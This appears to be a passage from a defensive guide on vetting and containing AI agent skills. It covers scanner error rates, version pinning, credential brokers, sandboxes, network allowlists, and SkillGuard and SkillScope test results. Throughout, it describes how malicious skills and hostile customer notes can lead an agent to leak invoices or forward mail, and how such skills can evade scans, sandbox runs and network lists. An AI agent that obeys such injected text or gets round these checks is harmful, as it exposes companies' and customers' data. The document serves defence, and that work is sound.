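SkillLite missed about a quarter of the attacks in the last column, which is the most realistic. Most of its errors were missed attacks that looked consistent with the skill's declared purpose. An overdue-invoices skill altered to email one extra person could escape detection for the same reason.

When Ou and colleagues removed the step in which SkillLite compares a skill with its purpose, the share of malicious skills it caught on SkillTrustBench fell from 96.1% to 29.2%. The SkillTrustBench results probably overstate SkillLite's performance, because the researchers left out 1,014 skills that the benchmark labels only as suspicious. The rival scanners that use a model might also do better with a larger model than the small one used in this test.

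### Running the skill in a sandbox

A reviewer can also run the skill in a sandbox with fake invoices and credentials and record what it does. This can expose disguised code, because a program that steals credentials has to send them somewhere.

But a test run shows only what the skill did that time. If an altered overdue-invoices skill copied an outsider on emails only for bills above €50,000, a test with small bills would show nothing unusual. An attacker can also delay the attack until the test is over, or have an outside server return harmless text to a tester and something else to a working agent. Longer runs with varied dates and amounts catch more, but no number of runs covers every condition an attacker might choose.

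### Why most alarms are false

Malicious skills made up at least a third of each test set that Ou and colleagues used. In public registries they are far rarer, which greatly changes what an alarm means. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious. A hypothetical scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
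| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Harmless | 4,992 | 94,848 | 99,840 |
| Total | 5,144 | 94,856 | 100,000 |

Only 152 of the 5,144 flagged skills (about 3%) are malicious. If the registry had 300 malicious skills instead of 160, the share would still be about 5%.

Reading the flagged skills at ten minutes each would take one person about 857 hours, or 21 working weeks. Only one in 34 would be malicious, so a tired reviewer might well start to skim. It would make sense to begin with the skills that have the most users or can reach the most valuable data.

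Running the flagged skills through a second scanner with the same error rates would raise the share that are malicious to about 37%, but only if the two scanners made independent mistakes. Scanners often check for the same things, so their mistakes may overlap. The original scanner would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.15% for half of the skills it flags to be malicious. SkillWard came closest to that rate on the registry attacks but caught only 7.1% of them.

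Real scanners can be much worse than the hypothetical one. Adversa AI found that the scanners it measured flagged between 9% and 62% of legitimate skills. It recommends treating scan results as advice rather than using them to block installations, because developers soon learn to ignore a scanner that blocks legitimate skills.

That is sound advice for a registry, but a small company can be stricter. If it wants 20 skills, a 5% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm, so it can easily hold back any flagged skill until someone has read it. It should also read the skills that aren't flagged, because a malicious skill can pass a scan.

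### Scanning by ClawHub and Anthropic

ClawHub scans skills after their authors publish them. It uses VirusTotal, a service that compares files with known malware, and a language model that analyses code. According to Guo and colleagues, these scans find known malware, embedded passwords and obvious prompt injection. They don't check whether a skill's documentation matches its behaviour, or what happens when an agent uses several skills together. ClawHub's scanner was among the systems that Trail of Bits bypassed.

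OWASP (2026) notes that Snyk and Vercel scan skills on skills.sh at installation. The registry still hosted the altered Paperclip skills until Zenity Labs found them.

Organisations on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan can switch on scanning for skills. It covers custom skills that people upload in claude.ai and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but not skills uploaded through the Skills API or the Claude Console. Claude Code reads skills from folders on the user's computer, so people can also add a skill there without an upload that Anthropic could scan.

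### Checking who published it

Anyone can name a skill after Google, so a company should check who published it and look at that account's history. OWASP attributes 1,184 malicious skills in the ClawHavoc campaign to 12 publisher accounts, an average of nearly 100 each. At the time, according to Adversa AI, publishing on ClawHub required little more than a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account.

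OWASP also recommends digital signatures. A signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the skill's exact files, which makes it harder for a stranger to impersonate the author. It doesn't show that the files are safe, because a careless author can sign a skill that prints passwords.

An attacker who takes over an author's repository can also inherit the author's good reputation. *Plugin4Shell*, a report from the security company AIR, counts 925 skills already in use that were open to attack after someone took over their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Checking the original author would not have revealed the problem.

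### Pinning a version and reviewing updates

Pinning protects a company if the author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, changes the skill after the review. The pin is usually a commit hash, a 40-character string that the version-control program Git computes from the files and their history. Changing one word of reminder-policy.md would produce a different hash. Red Hat (2026) warns that without a pin or a similar check, a user who reinstalls a skill gets whatever the author's main branch contains at the time.

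A pin is useful only if the harness enforces it. In September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that let an attacker replace the pinned version of a plugin (a package that can contain skills) in four major coding agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had no fix for GitHub Copilot when the flaw became public, and Google said it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program.

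AIR sells protection against attacks like this, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the problem was real. Registries can't fully solve it, so users need to update the harness. Trent (2026) adds in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that AIR reported the flaw in June and that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default.

Pinning a skill also blocks fixes. If the author of a public reminder skill fixes a bug that leaks tokens, the company keeps using the old version until someone pins the new one. That person should read the changes before approving the new version. For a skill as short as overdue-invoices, rereading the whole folder is safer, since a new line can be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with an old one.

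Some products instead recheck installed skills at intervals. Akto says its product does this about every six hours, so a harmful update that arrived just after a check could run for most of a working day. Pinning the skill's version would hold the update until someone reviewed it.

### What an approval covers

An approval applies to a skill's files as they were when someone reviewed them. It doesn't cover a web page the skill reads later, the newest version of a package that its script installs, or another skill that the agent loads alongside it. In June 2026, AIR reported that a harmless test skill had passed every scanner AIR tried and reached about 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

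The company can bring some of this material under review by copying an outside document into the skill folder, or by recording the document's hash and having the harness stop if the hash changes. It can pin software packages as well as the skill. Adversa AI also recommends recording which model the company used when it approved a skill, because a weaker model might follow a hostile customer note that the original model would have ignored.

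### Testing the checks against OWASP's list

OWASP published version 1.0 of its Agentic Skills Top 10 in August 2026. The risks below follow the summary by Ankerholz (2026), in *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP*:

| Risk | Checks that help | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious skills | Reading, scanning, sandbox runs | Attacks that resemble normal work or wait for a trigger |
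| Supply chain compromise | Author checks, pinning | Accounts that attackers took over before the review |
| Over-privileged skills | Comparison with the stated purpose | The scope of the agent's credentials |
| Insecure metadata | Author checks, reading the frontmatter | Convincing false names |
| Untrusted external instructions | Opening every link | Changes to the linked page after the review |
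| Weak isolation | None | Everything the agent can reach while it runs |
| Update drift | Pinning, reviewing updates | Repairs that a pinned skill doesn't receive |
| Poor scanning | Several different kinds of check | Attacks that get past all of them |
| No governance | None | Skills that employees install without telling anyone |
| Cross-platform reuse | A new review in each harness | Restrictions that the new harness ignores |

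The checks don't address weak isolation or missing governance. Governance requires at least an inventory of installed skills, their versions and who installed them, since nobody can review or remove a skill they don't know about. The checks also do little about excess privileges. Even after a perfect review of overdue-invoices, the agent would still have an administrator's token if the clerk had given it one.

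Adversa AI argues that companies should isolate agents and narrow their credentials before they spend money on scanning. The nine coding-agent incidents it catalogued from June 2025 to July 2026 all came from legitimate tools with too much authority and too little containment, and none involved a malicious skill. The catalogue ends just before Zenity Labs exposed the attack on skills.sh, so it may understate the danger from skills. That order still makes sense, because narrower permissions also limit the damage from a malicious skill that the checks miss.

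### Trusted sources or open registries

Anthropic advises using only skills that you wrote yourself or got from Anthropic. This avoids most hostile authors, but it also rules out useful skills from other software companies and individual experts. Anthropic also warns that even a trustworthy skill can become dangerous when something it depends on changes.

Most companies would lose less by limiting their use of public skills than the size of the registries suggests. SWE-Skills-Bench found that public skills for software work made almost no difference on average, although a few helped a lot. Choosing popular skills wouldn't avoid the risky ones, because SkillProbe marked roughly 20% to 35% of skills "conditional" at every download level.

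A private marketplace is a good compromise. *How to secure your organization's agent plugins in Posit Package Manager* (Allen, 2026) describes a commercial product that offers a company's internal plugins alongside public ones, all pinned to a snapshot that the company controls. Employees can then use public plugins without installing directly from an open registry, but someone still has to review what goes into the snapshot.

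The company should write its own overdue-invoices skill, because the valuable part is the company's reminder policy, but it can borrow ideas from a public skill such as invoice-chase. A public skill for an unfamiliar technical job may contain knowledge that nobody in the office has, in which case it is probably worth spending an hour reading it carefully.

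## How to limit what a skill can do with credentials

A skill can still go wrong after a careful review, because the reviewer may miss a bad line or a customer may put a false request in the data. The company should therefore limit the harm the agent can do, and enforce that limit outside the model. Narrowing the credential's permissions helps most. Hiding a credential from the agent prevents its theft, but the agent can still use it to do anything its permissions allow.

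### What each limit stops

A company can combine eight limits, each of which leaves some harm possible:

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate account for the agent | Use of the clerk's other rights | Anything the agent's own account may do |
| Narrow scopes | Operations the job doesn't need, such as deleting invoices | Misuse of the operations it does need |
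| Short-lived tokens | Use of a stolen token after it expires | Misuse during the run |
| A credential broker | Copying of the secret | Harmful requests that the broker's rules allow |
| A sandbox | Access to other files and programs on the computer | Harm through the files and tools inside it |
| A list of permitted network addresses | Direct connections to an attacker's server | Sending data through a permitted service |
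| Approval of irreversible acts | Actions that a person recognises as wrong | Mistakes that the person misses |
| Logs and revocation | Further harm once someone notices | Harm already done |

### Accounts, scopes and expiry

If the agent works under the clerk's login, the accounting service records everything the agent does under the clerk's name. If the agent has a separate account, the company can tell the agent's actions from the clerk's and can block the agent without blocking the clerk. Kenney and colleagues also recommend separate identities for reading and writing. An agent that is only listing late invoices then has no credential that could change one.

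A key can be so limited that exposing it does little harm. When a company runs an OpenAI agent in its own environment, OpenAI tells the company to give the program running there a key that can only connect environments. Code that the agent writes can read this key, so the company must keep its more powerful application key somewhere else.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. If overdue-invoices gets a new one-hour token each Monday, a working token exists for 52 hours a year instead of 8,760. Someone who finds Monday's token in a log on Tuesday can't use it. The short lifetime doesn't protect against a hostile instruction that the agent follows while the token still works.

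Under the current authorisation rules for MCP, dated 28 July 2026, an authorisation server issues short-lived tokens that are valid for one MCP server only, according to *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), an explainer from WorkOS, which sells login systems. The harness must name that server when it asks for a token, which makes it harder for a malicious server to obtain a token meant for another. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that the credentials a harness uses to identify itself stay tied to the authorisation server that issued them.

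These rules don't cover every connection. Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol's draft specification, and servers that communicate with the harness through a local program's input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead. An MCP server on the clerk's laptop could therefore follow the specification and still use a permanent key with every permission. Even a token that works with only one server may allow far more than the task requires.

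### One request through a broker

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a credential broker for agents that run on Anthropic's servers. Suppose overdue-invoices runs there and needs the list of unpaid invoices:

1. The agent runs a command that reads the accounting key from an environment variable. The variable contains only a placeholder, a meaningless string, which the command puts in the header of its request (the part that carries login details).
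2. As the request leaves the sandbox, the broker checks whether the accounting service's address is on the list for this credential. It also checks that the placeholder is in a permitted part of the request.
3. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key, outside the sandbox and outside the model's context window.
4. The accounting service checks the key and returns the invoices. The agent receives the invoices but never the key.

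If a malicious skill tells the agent to send the key to an attacker's website, the attacker gets the placeholder. The website's address isn't on the list, so the broker doesn't replace the placeholder with the key.

The second check matters because an agent often builds the body of a request from material it is working on. If hostile text got the agent to put the placeholder in a public comment, a broker that also replaced placeholders in the body could publish the real key. Anthropic's broker replaces them in both the headers and the body unless the developer restricts it to headers.

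The broker also can't hide secrets that come back in a reply. Some programs use a permanent key to fetch a temporary one, and Anthropic warns that the temporary key arrives in the sandbox unmasked. Anthropic advises developers to do that exchange themselves and store the temporary key in the vault.

None of these measures prevents misuse, because the accounting service checks the key but not the reason for the request. Kenney and colleagues estimated that a broker reduces the risk from hostile text in outside data only from 25 to 12 on their 25-point scale. They based these scores on judgement rather than measurement.

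A broker can reduce misuse if it checks more than the address. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the type of operation, the exact resource, the volume of data and the user's own rights. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which the broker limits the rate, destination and size of requests.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) goes further and has the broker grant specific actions instead of general access to a service. These grants resemble the capabilities that Hardy proposed after the billing-file incident. An agent granted only the action "read unpaid invoices" cannot request a deletion. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for testing it, so evidence for the idea is still limited.

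### Sandboxes and network lists

The broker protects only the secrets it holds, and the clerk's laptop may contain many others. A sandbox can keep the agent away from them, but the company needs to know which of the agent's tools it covers. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* points out that Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to the agent's own tools for reading and editing files. A script might be unable to open the clerk's cloud credentials while the agent could still read them with its file-reading tool. To block both, the company needs a sandbox and a separate rule that denies the file-reading tool access to the folders where the credentials are stored.

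Sandboxes also differ in strength. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that lightweight sandboxes and ordinary containers share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel but needs more computing power and is harder to set up. A lightweight sandbox is probably enough for an office running a skill it wrote itself, but a company that runs strangers' skills beside customer data has better reason to use a virtual machine.

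Network defaults vary even within one vendor's products. OpenAI's *Shell* describes hosted containers with no outside access by default, while the sandboxes in OpenAI's newer Agents API have full outside access unless the developer restricts it. The company Pluto Security found that access was also unrestricted by default when it tested Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service. Pluto Security called switching to limited networking the most useful security change a customer could make.

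| Hosted product | How the agent uses a secret | Default network access | How a company can narrow it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Managed Agents | Through a placeholder | Unrestricted | A list of permitted hosts |
| OpenAI hosted shell | Through a placeholder | Off | One list for the organisation and a shorter one for each request |
| OpenAI Agents API sandbox | Through a placeholder, if the secret is in a vault | On | Up to 100 exact host names, or no access at all |

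All three can therefore hide a secret, but two of them let a new sandbox contact any website by default. If a company using one of those two sets up only the vault, the key is protected, but a skill could still send the invoices elsewhere.

OpenAI recommends a small, stable list of allowed network destinations for the organisation and an even smaller one for each job. list_overdue.py only compares dates in a file, so its list can be empty. The connections to the four services can run outside the script's sandbox.

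A program may be able to get around a list of allowed addresses by disguising its real destination. Anthropic warns that its lightweight sandbox has this weakness because it relies on the host name the program provides and doesn't decrypt the traffic. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic prevents this but is harder to run.

### Approvals, logs and revocation

Approving a skill is different from approving each action it takes. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a skill to run working ransomware. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

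Approval is more useful just before an action that can't be undone. Kenney and colleagues would require it for money transfers, deletions, outside publication, bulk exports and changes to permissions. In the overdue-invoices skill, the clerk should approve the exact recipient and text of each email. The program that sends the email should refuse any draft that has changed since approval, because otherwise the agent could get approval for one message and send another.

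The broker is a good place to keep a log, because every request that uses a hidden credential passes through it and the agent can't edit the record. Kenney and colleagues advise removing keys and cookies from the log but keeping the connection used, the rule applied and an identifier that links related entries. OpenAI recommends recording both the addresses an agent requests and the ones it reaches. Reviewers should start with refused requests. For example, the overdue-invoices skill never needs to email a stranger, so even one attempt should be investigated.

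*Agent Authenticator* proposes tying the record more closely to a person. A person would sign a statement of what the agent may do, a hardware device would hold the key, and each record would link an action to the credential and the person who authorised it. This would help the company find out later whether the clerk had approved a particular email.

When something goes wrong, a company with a broker can cut off access in one place. Archiving a credential in Anthropic's vault erases the secret but keeps the record for an audit, while deleting it removes both. Anthropic rechecks credentials periodically, so archiving or deleting one also affects sessions that are already running, though perhaps not at once. Kenney and colleagues recommend practising these steps before an incident, which seems wise, since few people know offhand where to cancel a leaked token at the service itself.

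### A narrower overdue-invoices

In the original inventory, the agent could have as many as 16 permissions and needed four. The new design grants those four and narrows each one:

| Service | What the agent can do | What the service or a rule outside the agent refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting service | Read invoices | Any change, deletion or outgoing bill |
| Customer database | Read contact details and notes | Any change to a customer's record |
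| Email account | Send an approved reminder to a listed customer contact | Any other recipient, and all access to received mail |
| Team chat | Post in the finance channel | Posts in other channels, and all reading |

Read-only accounts are enough for the first two rows. Email is harder to limit because permission to send it usually covers every recipient. The company therefore needs a small MCP server that holds the email token and offers the agent one function, "send reminder". The agent supplies an invoice number and the text, and the server looks up the customer's address itself. The server also records what it has sent, so the agent doesn't need to search the Sent folder if a confirmation is lost.

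The agent gets its reading tokens at the start of the run. The email token becomes usable only after the clerk approves the drafts, because a one-hour token issued at the start could expire while the clerk is at lunch. All the tokens expire when the run ends.

These rules must be stored where the skill can't change them. If the list of permitted recipients were a file in the overdue-invoices folder, anyone who could change the skill could also change the list. The skill's author can propose permissions, but someone else in the company should grant them.

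### The customer's note in the new design

Suppose the customer database still contains the hostile note, a request to send the full list of unpaid invoices to a certain address. The agent reads the note on Monday and mistakes it for a request from the company.

The agent can't email the list to a stranger, because the email server accepts only an invoice number and looks up the address itself. A script can't upload the list, because the sandbox has no network access. The agent also can't replace a customer's address with the attacker's, because its database access is read-only. The log shows any failed attempt.

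But the person who wrote the note is a customer, and customers are on the list. The note could ask the agent to add everyone's unpaid bills to the writer's own reminder. The recipient is correct and the email account permits the message, so only the clerk can stop it. This design blocks leaks to strangers, but data can still leak to a dishonest customer.

The company can prevent that by also not letting the agent write the email's text. The email server could fill in reminder-email.md from the record of one invoice, so that the agent chooses only the invoice and the reminder stage. A request in a note then could not add another customer's debt to the email.

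A false note could still cause a missed or mistaken reminder, and the agent could still post a misleading summary in the finance channel, where staff may trust it. The company would lose time, money and perhaps a customer's goodwill, but it can correct these mistakes more easily than it can recall a leaked list of debts.

The list of contacts also has to be reliable. If anyone can change a customer's address through the company's website without a check, an attacker could put their own address on the list before Monday.

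### Enforcing permissions while a skill runs

Building a special email server for every skill would be a lot of work, so researchers have tried more general controls. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a permission manifest, a file that lists what the skill may do. Each entry allows an action, forbids it or requires confirmation, and can add conditions such as "only inside this folder". The manifest resembles an Android app's permission list and, unlike allowed-tools, it restricts the agent.

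SkillGuard checks every tool call before the harness runs it. Shell commands are hard to check because one command can do many things, so a second model reads the command and any script it refers to and identifies the permissions they need. If that analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command. In one test, an altered document-editing skill ran a "backup" script that sent the document to an outside server. The skill's manifest didn't list sending data to the web, so SkillGuard stopped the script.

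Pan and colleagues tested this on 50 attacks that blended into the skill's normal work and 50 obvious ones, all from the Skill-Inject benchmark. They ran each attack with three agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the results. In each cell, the first figure is without SkillGuard and the second is with it:

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's task completed |
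| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0% → 54.0% | 56.0% → 36.0% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24.0% → 6.0% | 48.0% → 14.0% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% → 2.0% | 6.0% → 4.0% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

Overall, enforcement stopped a little under half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With 150 runs in each condition, drops of this size are unlikely to be chance (about 2.9 and 3.7 standard errors, if the runs are independent). The Claude result shows little because so few attacks worked without enforcement. All three models are small and dated, so the starting rates may not apply to current models.

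The test also gave SkillGuard good manifests, which two of the researchers wrote by hand from the safe version of each skill, before anyone tampered with it. A hostile author who writes both the skill and its manifest can ask for every permission, and someone has to notice that the request is excessive.

A manifest is also useless if the skill changes after approval. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes checking at each action that the skill and all its dependencies are still the versions someone approved. This extends version pinning from installation to the whole run.

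### Stolen data in permitted channels

The attacks that got past SkillGuard mostly used permissions the skill needed. One altered email skill had the agent forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". The manifest allowed the skill to send email, and nothing in the manifest distinguished this forwarding from ordinary use. Another attack told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which takes the same permissions as any other edit.

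Network lists have the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that an agent can send stolen data to any permitted domain. An attacker may have an account with the company's email provider, and hostile text could give the agent the key to that account. A network list can't block the attacker's account without also blocking the company's, because both use the same address.

The best defense is to control what the agent sends and under whose account. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker that overwrites the login header of a matching request, which would replace any key an attacker had put there. A broker that only replaces placeholders might let the attacker's key through. Pan and colleagues suggest listing permitted domains and web addresses in the manifest, but that alone wouldn't stop an email skill from writing to the wrong person. The "send reminder" function would prevent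 this because it fixes the recipient and the text.

More general rules of this kind are in development. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* reviews several systems, including VIGIL, which enforces rules about the order of actions, the values in each request and where data may flow. A rule about data flow could keep one customer's balance out of another customer's email without requiring fixed wording for the whole email.

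### Approval by habit

An approval screen is a poor defence if the user approves every request. A clerk who approves seven harmless reminders each Monday will see 364 in a year, and may stop reading them long before then.

SkillGuard's results give some idea of how much protection remains when a user clicks "yes" to everything. Instead of using human reviewers, Pan and colleagues automatically approved every request that the manifest listed. Attack success still fell by 14.7 and 18.7 percentage points, because SkillGuard blocked actions outside the manifest without asking anyone. A careful reviewer could have stopped more attacks, but the study didn't measure how many.

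This is a good reason to use fixed rules wherever the right answer never changes, so that the clerk doesn't have to decide each week whether the agent may delete an invoice. With fewer prompts, the clerk can pay more attention to those that need judgement, such as a first reminder to an important customer. The screen could also show anything unusual at the top, such as an address that has changed since the last reminder.

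SkillGuard lets a user approve an action for the rest of the session, which reduces repeated prompts. The approval keeps its original conditions, so permission to edit files in one folder doesn't extend to another.

### Limits that break useful work

Tight limits can make an agent slower and keep it from finishing tasks. SkillGuard reduced the number of completed tasks only with Codex, from 40 of 41 to 32, and losing a fifth of its completed tasks would tempt a company to switch the protection off. Pan and colleagues think SkillGuard may have blocked legitimate steps that the manifest had left out. Codex also took almost twice as long, averaging 365 seconds instead of 190, partly because it made new plans after each refusal. Across the three agents, SkillGuard increased token use by an average of 24.7%.

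Permissions that depend on the task can avoid much of this loss. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that the same action can be right for one request and wrong for another. It describes a skill for tracking working hours that was supposed to draw a chart from local records, but also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history. Sending the report would have been fine if the user had asked for it.

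SkillScope tests whether the user's request authorises an action, and reruns the task without the action to see whether it was necessary. It found that 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%) did more than the request called for in at least one realistic case. It then rewrites such skills so that the extra action happens only when the task requires it.

Wu and colleagues compared SkillScope's rewriting with removing the extra actions from 95 skills. Agents completed 144 of 249 legitimate tasks after the removal and all 249 after the rewriting. The rewriting also reduced the number of cases in which an agent took an excessive action from 472 to 54. It cut excessive actions by 86% to 90% in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae.

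But SkillScope's conditions are weaker than SkillGuard's because many of them are sentences in SKILL.md that the model has to interpret. Some of the remaining 54 cases arose because the agent overlooked a new condition among the surrounding instructions. Hostile text could presumably also persuade an agent to ignore a condition. The method suits non-malicious skills that do too much, but a company facing hostile text still needs limits outside the model.

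For overdue-invoices, the company could log what the agent does for a few weeks with made-up customers, then grant only the permissions the job used. It should expect this trial to miss some cases. For example, a customer may ask to pay in three instalments, which the fixed email template doesn't cover. The agent can then report the request in the finance channel, and the clerk can write the email.
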